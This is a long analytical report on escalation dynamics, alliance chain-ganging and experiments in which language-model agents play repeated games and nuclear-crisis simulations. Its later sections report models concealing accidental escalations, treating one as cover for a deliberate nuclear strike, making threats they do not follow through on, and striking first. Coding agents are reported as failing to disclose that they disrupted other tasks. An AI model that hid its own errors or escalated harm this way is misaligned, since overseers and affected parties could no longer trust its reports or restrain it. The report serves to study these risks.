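Richardson's model also covers hostility that has a lasting cause as well as a single incident. Suppose each state's grievance would lead it to hold one unit of arms if the other had none. If *k*/*a* and *l*/*b* are both 0.5, each state ends up with two units. At 0.9 each ends up with ten, and at 1.1 there is no stable level. When these ratios are already close to one, a small increase in how strongly the states react can therefore lead to far more arms.

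The model relies on the burden of escalating to slow the race. An agent that can block a rival with almost no effort has little such restraint unless its designer adds some. The equations also put no upper limit on escalation, whereas a real agent eventually runs out of processes to kill or accounts to disable.

### The 23-million-dollar book

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs with a combined gain above one quickly drove the price of a book into the millions of dollars. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Someone in his lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

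Eisen worked out both sellers' rules from their prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together the two rules raised prices by about 27% a day. On 18 April bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, apparently because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At 27% a day, bordeebook's price would take only about 51 days to climb back to $23 million.

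Each rule made some commercial sense. The first seller probably had a copy and wanted to undercut everyone else slightly. Eisen's best guess was that the second had no copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it, so its price had to be well above the competitor's. The case shows only how two harmless rules can form a runaway feedback loop, since neither seller was retaliating. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, the product of the two multipliers would have been just below one, and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

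Neither program checked whether its price was reasonable. Eisen and the people he talked to could use the pricing rules to predict a seller's price to five significant digits, and they began thinking about how to exploit this. Similarly, someone who knew two agents' retaliation rules could work out how small an incident would start a serious conflict.

### How language models respond to defection

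Language models differ widely in how they respond to a defection in repeated games. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then cooperated, as an agent that had made one mistake might. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a later experiment with people and GPT-5.2, reports that GPT-4 tended to be unforgiving after a single defection.

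Other early models were more lenient. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round games against opponents that defected at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3, however, was consistently uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Random defections resemble mistakes, but these opponents did not react to the models' moves, so no feud could develop.

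In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models played one another and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They recorded how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows the results from a tournament with three models, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. A strict tit-for-tat player would have 100%, 0%, 100% and 0% in the first four columns.

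| Model | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection | Implied mutual cooperation against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from each model's four percentages. It shows how often both players would cooperate in a very long game if the model followed those percentages exactly and played a copy of itself. The real matches lasted about nine rounds on average, and the models could take earlier rounds into account as well as the previous one. All three models cooperated at least 98.7% of the time after mutual cooperation, but Gemini would spend far longer in conflict because it so rarely returned to cooperation after a rare defection.

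The models also seemed to forgive more when defections were often random. In another tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros kept a random player in the pool throughout. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated 23.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% in a similar tournament where the random player could die out. Gemini's rate was 11.0%, compared with 3.4%. Each tournament ran only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

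None of these experiments introduced errors into a model's own moves. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) introduced them into strategies that models had written in advance. Four models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and converted them into code. The programs then played 1,000-round matches, with or without a 10% chance that each move would be reversed. In simulated populations of 12 agents, successful types replaced less successful ones until only one type remained.

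When the three types started in equal numbers, errors made an all-aggressive population more likely for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the basic prompt, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 2% to 24%. For GPT-5.4 Mini with a prompt that asked it to revise its strategies, the share that ended all-cooperative fell from 70% to 42%. But even with errors, aggressive strategies took over in only 14% to 40% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The errors mostly removed the cooperative strategies' advantage without giving aggressive ones a clear lead.

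A program written in advance can't check whether a defection was an accident. A model that chooses each move as it plays might, but giving it a longer record of past moves may not help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many earlier rounds models could see, from none to 80, and found that longer recall weakened their intention to cooperate, possibly because old defections stay in view after they stop being relevant.

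These experiments reveal little about response gain because the models could not choose how severely to retaliate. Simulated crises, where models choose among many levels of force, test it more directly.

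## When do pledges of mutual defence spread a conflict?

A pledge of mutual defence commits each member to act against whoever attacks a partner. It spreads a conflict when it fails to prevent the first incident and allies then join in without establishing who caused it. It can still prevent more conflict than it spreads, because it makes every member more dangerous to attack.

### Two blocs of three

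Suppose six companies each run an agent in the same data centre. Agents A1, A2 and A3 have pledged to defend one another, and so have B1, B2 and B3. A bug makes A1 shut down one of B1's services, and B1 blocks A1 in return. A simple way to measure how far the conflict spreads is to count hostile pairs, each consisting of an A agent and a B agent that are acting against each other.

Without pledges there is one hostile pair, A1 and B1. If the pledges are unconditional, each agent sides with its partners no matter who started the fight. When B2 and B3 block A1, its partners A2 and A3 come to its aid. Soon all three agents in one bloc are fighting all three in the other, so one bug has produced nine hostile pairs.

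The pledges could instead make an exception for a partner that strikes first. B2 and B3 still act against A1, but A2 and A3 stay out, which leaves three hostile pairs. This works only if A2 and A3 know that A1 struck first. If each of them wrongly blames the other bloc with probability *m*, each adds three hostile pairs with that probability, so the expected number is

3 + (2 × 3*m*) = 3 + 6*m*.

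| Pledge | Hostile pairs after A1's accident |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Allies stay out if their partner struck first, and always know when it did | 3 |
| The same, but A1's allies blame the wrong side a quarter of the time | 4.5 on average |
| The same, but A1's allies blame the wrong side half the time | 6 on average |
| Unconditional | 9 |

Sometimes nobody struck first, as when a log file filled the shared disk. Each bloc may still blame the other, and then an exception for allies that struck first makes no difference.

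The exception is also easy to write badly. Suppose each agent must defend a partner against anyone that partner hasn't attacked. A1 never attacked B2 or B3, so when they block A1, A2 and A3 must act against them. B2 and B3 never attacked A2 or A3, so B1 must then defend B2 and B3. All nine pairs become hostile even though every agent knows exactly what happened. To prevent this, the rule has to treat the response by B2 and B3 as part of the incident that A1 began.

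### When is deterrence worth the spread?

Suppose that without pledges there would be 100 incidents a year, some accidental and some deliberate, each creating one hostile pair. Suppose also that unconditional pledges prevent every deliberate attack but no accidents, and that under them each accident creates nine hostile pairs. The pledges then reduce the total from 100 hostile pairs to 90 if ten incidents are accidents, but raise it to 108 if twelve are. If each hostile pair does the same harm, unconditional pledges therefore reduce total harm only when fewer than one incident in nine is accidental.

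If pledges don't cover partners that strike first, they help as long as fewer than one incident in three is accidental. If A1's allies blame the wrong side half the time, that limit falls to one in six.

These limits depend heavily on the assumption that pledges deter every deliberate attack. An attack that goes ahead despite unconditional pledges also produces nine hostile pairs, so even without accidents, the pledges would have to prevent more than eight in nine deliberate attacks to reduce the number of hostile pairs. If 5% of incidents are accidents, they have to prevent about 94%. If the pledges include the exception and allies always know who struck first, preventing about 70% is enough.

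Treating every hostile pair as equally harmful makes pledges look worse than they are if deliberate attacks do more harm than accidents. If a deliberate attack does ten times as much harm as a hostile pair created by an accident, unconditional pledges help as long as fewer than five in nine incidents are accidents. Counting pairs also leaves out each agent's response gain, so three pairs that retaliate heavily could do more damage than nine that barely respond.

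Bloc size matters more than any of this. Two blocs of ten can form 100 hostile pairs, so unconditional pledges within each bloc would help only if fewer than one incident in a hundred were accidental. With the exception and perfect information, the limit rises to one in ten.

The calculation also assumes that pledges don't change how agents behave towards outsiders. An agent with five allies may take risks it wouldn't take alone, which would increase the number of incidents.

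### Chain-ganging and July 1914

Political scientists call the spread of war through alliances *chain-ganging*, after prisoners shackled together. When one state goes to war, its allies have to join it. According to E-International Relations, a reckless state can exploit this by taking more risks, because it knows its cautious partner will have to fight beside it.

The opposite failure is *buck-passing*, where each state leaves the fighting to someone else. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz held that a world of several great powers is prone to both errors, but his theory couldn't predict which would occur. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argued that the outcome depends on whether leaders believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. If leaders expect attackers to win quickly, an ally may be defeated before help arrives, so states that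 depend on the ally for their own security support it at once and without conditions. If they expect defenders to hold out, they can wait and let others do the fighting. Christensen and Snyder used this to explain why Europe's powers rushed to support their allies in 1914 but held back in the 1930s.

The First World War began after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia mobilised its army in support of Serbia. Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France on 3 August. German troops then entered Belgium on their way to France, and Britain declared war on Germany.

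Treaties explain only part of how war spread in 1914, although the result looks like the nine hostile pairs. No treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia. Germany's treaty with Austria-Hungary covered a Russian attack, yet Germany promised its support in early July, before Russia had done anything. Britain had no defence treaty with France or Russia, and went to war citing an 1839 guarantee of Belgium's neutrality. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed out on the grounds that its allies had started the war, then joined the other side in 1915.

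Historians also disagree about whether the war was unintended. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders used the crisis to pursue a war they wanted. If he was right, the alliances gave Germany an opportunity for war more than they forced it to fight. July 1914 is good evidence that support for allies can turn a local conflict into a general one, but much weaker evidence that binding pledges were the reason, because several governments did more than their treaties required and one did less.

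### How treaties limit their own triggers

Italy could stay out because its treaty required it to help only if others attacked its allies without direct provocation. Many defence treaties have a similar condition, which corresponds to the exception for partners that strike first. A government still has to decide what counts as provocation, and it can decide doubtful cases to suit itself.

Treaties can also limit where a pledge applies. The North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, covers attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. Its pledge therefore did not apply when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in 1982.

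A pledge can also leave the response open. After an armed attack on one NATO member, every other member must assist it, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary". That could mean sending an army or medical supplies. In the two-bloc example, an ally with this much freedom could honour its pledge without creating another hostile pair.

The military convention that France and Russia agreed in the 1890s left much less room for discretion. If any member of the rival alliance mobilised, both countries were to mobilise immediately, without consulting each other. This was about as close to an automatic rule as treaties of that period came, and it was triggered by preparation for war rather than by an attack. Even so, France did not mobilise when Austria-Hungary first mobilised against Serbia, but waited until 1 August 1914.

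Each of these limits makes a pledge less likely to turn an accident into a wider conflict, but leaving an agent discretion also makes its pledge a weaker deterrent. Schelling made the same point about threats.

### Do alliances deter attacks?

Statistical studies of alliances mostly support deterrence, though researchers dispute the result. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, examined when one state starts a militarised dispute with another by threatening, displaying or using force. Leeds separated alliances by what the allies had promised, whereas earlier studies had often treated them all alike. A potential target was less likely to face a dispute if it had allies pledged to defend it. Disputes were more likely if the potential attacker had allies pledged to join an attack or stay neutral.

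A later study by Leeds and Jesse Johnson covered defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. According to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a summary from Rice University, states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding is evidence against the worry that allies make a state reckless.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, divided the historical record into ten-year periods, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the frequency of conflict before and after. They concluded that defensive alliances do not deter conflict and can provoke it.

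Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of an alliance. States often look for allies when they expect trouble. Suppose a state has two disputes in five years, signs a defence pact because it sees a threat growing, and then has three disputes in the next five years. Comparing the two periods would suggest that the pact did harm, even if the state would have had five disputes without it. Comparing different states can also mislead, because a state that can attract strong allies may have other advantages that discourage attack.

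In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson adopted many of their critics' changes to the research design and still found that defence pacts deter conflict. The political scientist James Morrow argues in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* that both datasets in this debate included cases that can't distinguish provocation from deterrence. Reanalysing them, he found evidence that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliance, and provoke only without such a history. Newly deployed agents would usually have no such history, so if the pattern applied to them, pledges would be most dangerous between agents that had just met.

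All these studies measure whether a conflict starts or how often conflicts occur. They help estimate how many deliberate attacks pledges prevent, but not how far an incident spreads when deterrence fails. Judging by these studies, defence pacts probably prevent some attacks, but nothing in them suggests that pacts prevent eight in nine, the minimum that unconditional pledges need in the two-bloc example.

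Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* studies the major powers between 1816 and 1965. It finds that war was more likely when alliances clustered into two blocs, but that the wars that broke out were smaller when military power was concentrated in two states, a condition that often accompanies two-bloc alliances. These are correlations among a handful of powers, and states may well form blocs because they expect a war. Still, they give some reason to doubt that two tightly allied blocs deter each other as reliably as the calculation assumes.

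### How often do allies get dragged in?

The United States has rarely entered a war because an alliance obliged it to. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every US military conflict since 1948, when the country had more than 60 formal allies. He found only five possible cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, the United States had other motives, or one ally restrained the other. In most conflicts, the United States fought alongside allies because their interests coincided, and it often had to persuade reluctant allies to take part.

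Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a security commitment, restrained an ally from attacking others, or both. He looked only at conflicts that involved the United States militarily, so he could not fully count the conflicts that alliances had prevented.

Alliances may seldom drag a state into war, but a count of cases can understate the danger. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who called Vietnam "a pretty big exception". If the few wars that do result are very large, they cause most of the harm.

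The United States is also an unusual ally. It was stronger than any of its partners, so it could refuse to help them, write loopholes into its treaties or threaten to withdraw its protection. A weaker state that depends on one powerful ally may not be able to do any of this. Beckley's study therefore shows that a large network of pledges can last for decades with little entanglement, at least when the strongest member can decide each time whether to fight.

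### Allies, attackers and trade

Alliances can also help states attack. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, built a model in which allies can coordinate either to defend a country or to conquer one. An attack succeeds if the attackers are strong enough to defeat the target and whichever of its allies haven't joined them. A network of alliances is stable if it meets three conditions:

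- no country is open to a successful attack;
- no two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance;
- every alliance is necessary, so that a country that dropped one would become open to attack.

The last condition reflects the assumption that alliances take resources to maintain. Jackson and Nei proved that with three or more countries, no network with any alliances meets all three conditions, regardless of how strong each country is or whether weapons favour attackers or defenders.

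A ring of five countries, each allied with its two neighbours, is not stable. If countries 3 and 5 form a new alliance, country 3 and its allies 2, 4 and 5 can attack country 1 together. Country 1's only allies are 2 and 5, which have joined the attack, so it must defend itself alone. The ring can be stable only if country 1 is able to hold off the other four, but then it doesn't need allies and will drop them to save the cost.

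Trade can make alliances stable, because it gives countries a reason to keep allies they don't need for defence, and because they lose business if they attack a trading partner. Suppose all countries are equally strong, each does best with ten trading allies, and the spoils of conquering a country are small compared with the lost trade. Then any network in which every country has ten allies is stable if attackers need at least 22% more strength than defenders to win.

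The historical pattern fits the model. Between 1816 and 1950, a country had about 2.5 alliances on average, and nearly a third of alliances disappeared within five years. From 1951 to 2003, the average was about 10.5, and only 5% disappeared that quickly. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960. Part of that fall is due to the growing number of countries, but wars per country also fell by two thirds.

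Nuclear weapons and democracy also spread over the same period, and many other things changed, so we can't conclude from the trend that trade was the cause. Jackson and Nei also compared individual countries between 1950 and 2000. A country with one more trading partner had about 8% lower odds of being at war, but this estimate was only weakly significant and lost significance when they controlled for lasting differences between countries.

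The two-bloc example is a simplification. In their data, 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 had at least three countries on one side, but none was fought between two blocs in which every member was allied with the rest of its bloc. Only a third of the possible alliances among defenders existed, compared with 61% among attackers. Real wars have spread through partial and overlapping connections, and many countries fought alongside others to which they had made no pledge.

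Countries in this model don't have to help their allies. They join a war only when they gain from it, and they know one another's strength, so wars don't start by accident or spread automatically. The model is a useful account of when states choose to attack or defend, but it doesn't show what would happen after a false alarm in a dense network of binding pledges.

### Language models in a crisis over Greenland

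The closest experiment with language models and alliances had no automatic pledges either. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated a dispute in which the United States tries to gain control of Greenland, a territory of its NATO ally Denmark. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, all six players chose simultaneously from eight actions. Four of these counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave the alliance.

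Adl and Williams completed 3,604 games. They varied the language of the prompt, the instructions to the model playing Russia, and the framing of the dispute. Some prompts presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, some stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, some did both, and the rest did neither.

| Framing (games in English) | Share of actions that were escalatory |
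|---|---|
| Neither | 10.7% |
| Acquisition presented as a real possibility | 28.6% |
| International law stressed | 10.9% |

Every model became more aggressive when the prompt emphasised coercion, though Claude Opus 4.7 changed very little and Kimi K2.6 changed most. Escalation tended to rise in later rounds when a player began with military posturing, and games that began with cooperative offers tended to stay cooperative. Adl and Williams give no figures for either pattern. The early move may not have caused what followed, because the same prompt could have made the models aggressive throughout.

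Escalation fell from 22.2% of actions to 16.1% when Russia was instructed to disrupt cooperation. The researchers had expected it to rise. They suggest that a visible troublemaker may have encouraged the others to show restraint and appeal to institutions.

The data have serious problems. Adl and Williams classified 1,160 of the archive's 3,615 files, which include a few repeated runs, as output from a stand-in program instead of a real model, and they could not classify another 270. None of the Danish or Chinese games was clearly real, so they based their main conclusions on the English games, but about 12% of those also came from the stand-in. When a model failed to respond, the software recorded a cooperative offer, which probably made the players look more peaceful than they were. The large effect of framing is probably real despite these problems, but small differences between models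 may not be.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how conflicts spread from one ally to the next. Its main measure is the share of aggressive actions, not the number of players fighting, and it treats NATO as a single player. The coercion comes from inside the alliance, where a pledge to defend members against outsiders gives little guidance.

Adl and Williams model the choice that individual NATO members would face and show how discretion can lead to buck-passing. In a simplified version, suppose that upholding the alliance's rules is worth 2 to each member, while enforcing them imposes a burden of 6, shared equally among those that take part. A member that stays out gets 0. A member that acts alone gets −4, with two others it gets 0, and with three others it gets 0.5. All the members may join or none may, depending on what each expects the others to do. An automatic pledge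 would remove this uncertainty, so it could rescue a victim that hesitant allies would have abandoned, but it would also protect an ally that had caused the trouble itself.

### From states to software agents

Both states and software agents can be unsure who is to blame for an incident. Members of Serbia's military intelligence helped the assassins in 1914, but historians still disagree about how much the Serbian government knew. Agents have logs, but a log may show only which process was active when a service failed. The coding agents in *ClashBench* often failed to report that they had disrupted another task, so an ally relying on such a report would not learn that its partner had struck first.

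Software agents may also make the same mistake. Suppose each of A1's two allies blames the wrong side 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both join the conflict 4% of the time. If both run the same model on the same log, their errors may coincide, and both could join up to 20% of the time. The expected number of hostile pairs is 4.2 in either case, but shared errors can make the full nine-pair conflict up to five times as likely.

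Six agents with automatic rules could go from one bug to nine hostile pairs before anyone read the first alert. States usually have more time. In 1914, a month passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the first declaration of war, and another week passed before Britain joined. Governments used the time to exchange proposals for mediation. They didn't prevent the war, but Italy had time to decide that its treaty didn't apply.

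AI agents may also lack the freedom that states have to abandon an ally. Much of the reassuring evidence about states comes from cases in which governments interpreted their pledges narrowly, restrained their partners or broke their word. A script that blocks whoever attacks a partner does none of these things unless its author included an exception. A language model applying a written instruction has more room for judgement.

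Trade might restrain agents as well as states, since an agent that blocks a supplier loses the supplier's services. But an agent that follows a fixed rule will consider this loss only if someone wrote it into the rule.

Pledges between agents could be much easier to form than alliances between states. A government has to negotiate a treaty, coordinate its forces and justify the expense, and distance limits whom it can fight. An agent could join a hundred defence pacts by accepting a hundred messages, and could block any account it can reach. Denser alliance networks among states have coincided with fewer wars, but those states could choose whether to fight. If every pledge between agents were automatic and unconditional, the same accident would draw in more agents with each new pact, and one agent that belonged to two otherwise separate blocs would be enough to spread a conflict between them.

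## How have language-model agents responded to accidents and clashes?

Language-model agents have mostly treated accidents and interference as deliberate, and many have responded with more force. But in the experiment closest to real work, one model's agents nearly always reached a truce. None of the experiments below randomly assigned binding commitments to some agents and not others, so they can't show whether commitments make these reactions better or worse.

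### A nuclear crisis with built-in accidents

The first experiments of this kind tested whether models escalate at all. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons.

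In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London included accidents in games between language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both players moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only on the following turn. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centres. Each action had a score that the models couldn't see. Returning to pre-crisis positions scored 0, the mildest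 nuclear signal 125, a limited nuclear strike 450 and full nuclear war 1,000.

Accidents could happen only to actions that scored 125 or more. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how likely the player thought a miscalculation was. When an accident happened, the software replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. The software told the player about the accident, but the opponent saw only the harsher action.

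### Silence on one side, blame on the other

Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The software prompted the player each time to consider telling the opponent, but no model ever did so. Some looked for ways to benefit from the accident. Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent would think both were part of a plan, and GPT-5.2 saw a chance to seem unpredictable.

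Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate acts. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances.

It was often reasonable to suspect intent, though. Claude went beyond its announcement in at least 60% of its actions that scored 200 or more. Accidents should have affected at most 15% of such actions, so an opponent that always assumed intent would have been right about these surprises at least three times in four. GPT-5.2 went well beyond its announcements in only about 10% of all its actions, so a jump from it was more reason to suspect an accident. Accidents are easier to recognise when an agent usually does what it announces and the other side keeps track.

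It is also unsurprising that the models did not tell their opponents about accidents. An opponent had little reason to believe such a message, because a player that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed an accident. The rules also gave the players little reason to reassure each other, since the side that took the more severe action gained territory from the other.

These rules also bear on another of Payne's findings, that no model ever made a concession. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, the mildest a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of the actions taken. But under the rules, a player that was milder than its opponent lost territory, and the prompts included warnings against weakness. In one, allies would defect if the players backed down, and in another,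 the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The result is decent evidence that models can fail to concede even when they are losing, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to make a concession that could help both sides.

### Two accidental nuclear wars

Players launched full nuclear attacks three times. Gemini chose to launch one, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 launched the other two by accident. In one game, it had chosen a final nuclear warning. The only higher step was full nuclear war, so an accident of any size would have led to it. In the other game, it had chosen several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then raised this by three steps, to full nuclear war.

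GPT-5.2 didn't intend either of these wars, but it had already escalated to a point where one error could be catastrophic, as a state does when it makes a threat that leaves something to chance. The accidents couldn't have started the conflicts, because the simulation imposed them only on players that had already sent a nuclear signal or done something worse. The games therefore test how a serious crisis gets out of control, but provide little evidence about how a small incident starts one.

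Both accidents also happened in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of games, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem far more restrained than it was. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the scenarios with deadlines also described different crises, including threats to the state's survival.

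### Did the accidents make things worse?

Payne's results can't show whether the accidents increased escalation. Accidents occurred in 86% of games mainly because of the game settings. Each game had about 13 nuclear-level actions. If each action has a 10% chance of going wrong, about 75% of games will have at least one accident, and a 15% chance raises this to 88%.

That left only three games without an accident, and they are a poor comparison group. One appears to be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear signal in 40 turns, and an accident would have pushed one of them higher. This doesn't show that the lack of accidents kept the game calm, since a calm game has fewer actions that can go wrong.

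A better test would be to replay each game from the turn of the accident, several times with the accident and several times without it. The difference between the two sets would be the accident's effect. The quotations from the models' reasoning are useful evidence that opponents misread accidents, but we can't tell from them how much the misreading changed what happened next.

### Threats that bound nobody

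The players also made 285 conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, Payne puts the rate at 18% in one place and 14% in another, the second based on only 28 cases. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents and more often provoked escalation.

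The figure for threats probably understates how well they worked, because the other 73% includes opponents that stayed at the same level as well as those that escalated. A threat meant to prevent escalation has succeeded if the opponent stays at the same level. There is also no comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat, when opponents might have de-escalated more or less often.

Nothing in the game made players carry out their threats, so the threats were conditional promises without a commitment device. GPT-5.2 made 241 and often did much less than it had threatened. Claude made 34, and its actions matched its words more closely. Yet opponents de-escalated on the following turn at nearly the same rate, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's, so credibility didn't appear to make threats more effective on that turn.

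Payne also suggests that conflict can speed up when each side finds the other credible. The evidence is one game per model, in which the model played a copy of itself.

| Players | Credibility of each side | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

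The two Claude players believed each other's threats and fought quickly to a decisive result. The two GPT-5.2 players also found each other credible, but their game ran to the maximum length without serious escalation. These results give no reason to think that credibility itself speeds up conflict, and the three games in the table also used different scenarios. More plausibly, the effect of credibility depends on what each side is expected to do. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint when there was no deadline, so the copy it played against had little to fear.

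The outcome did seem to depend on which models were playing. In the same scenario that GPT-5.2 had played against itself, a game between GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated as far as a nuclear attack on a military base in the other side's homeland and ended after 19 turns. A game between Claude and Gemini escalated further, to threats against major cities, and ended after 16. Each of these results again comes from a single game. But if the pattern is real, a developer that tests its agent only against copies of that agent could miss how it behaves with other developers' agents.

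### Attacking before anything has gone wrong

Models will also attack when there has been no incident. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a game in which each could attack or do nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent did worst if it did nothing while the other attacked. The game ended as soon as either agent attacked, so neither could retaliate.

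GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played four versions of the game 20 times. In the basic version, two agents played without knowing when the game would end. The other three versions added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. In the table, the share of agents that attacked is calculated from the number of attackers in each game.

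| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Agents that attacked | Attacks that came in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 65% | 49% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81% | 62% | 59 of 65 |
| Known end after ten periods | 100% | 83% | 60 of 80 |
| Public messages | 43% | 26% | 33 of 34 |

Three agents fought more often than two, both because more agents mean more chances that somebody will attack and because each agent was more likely to attack. In 33 of the 65 three-agent games that ended in violence, all three attacked at once. An agent with two neighbours has to trust both of them, and GPT-5 reasoned that if either might attack, attacking first would avoid its worst result.

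A known end is dangerous because of backward induction. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other agent does. If both agents will attack in the tenth period, there is nothing to protect in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Gemini and GPT-5 both explicitly reasoned this way. Every version of the game had a maximum of ten periods, so the versions differed only in whether the agents knew this.

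Claude Sonnet's results varied most across versions of the game. It never attacked in the basic version, but 30% of its games ended in an attack when there were three agents, and all of them did when the game had a known end. GPT-5 was the most aggressive, with attacks in 96% of its games overall.

Public messages appear to have reduced attacks, but probably not because of anything the agents read. Nearly all the attacks came in the first period, and the agents could not read each other's messages until the second. Even so, first-period attacks occurred in 33 games with messages, compared with 51 without. The agents may have been more patient because they expected to be able to talk. Games without a first-period attack nearly always stayed peaceful, with or without messages.

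The messages weren't binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one turn in advance, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack if both sides had been certain to comply. In another, an agent replied to a peaceful proposal by saying it was attacking immediately.

Chupilkin found that 27 of the 34 wars in games with messages had a single attacker, compared with 25 of 52 in the basic version. So fewer games ended in war because both agents feared each other, but an agent that chose peace could still lose to one that didn't. The experiment measures how readily models strike first when waiting is risky, but not how a feud develops, because the first attack always ended the game.

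### How much depends on the question

In a third approach, researchers ask models for a single decision. In August 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the details and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios described a crisis or conflict in which a state had to decide how far to escalate. The models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

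In these escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, with two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, at the low and high ends respectively. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers.

Models often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question five times. All five answers matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This happened on 42% of questions for DeepSeek and 13% for Gemini. It would be hard for others to predict whether an agent this inconsistent would carry out a threat, and its behavior can't be predicted from a single test.

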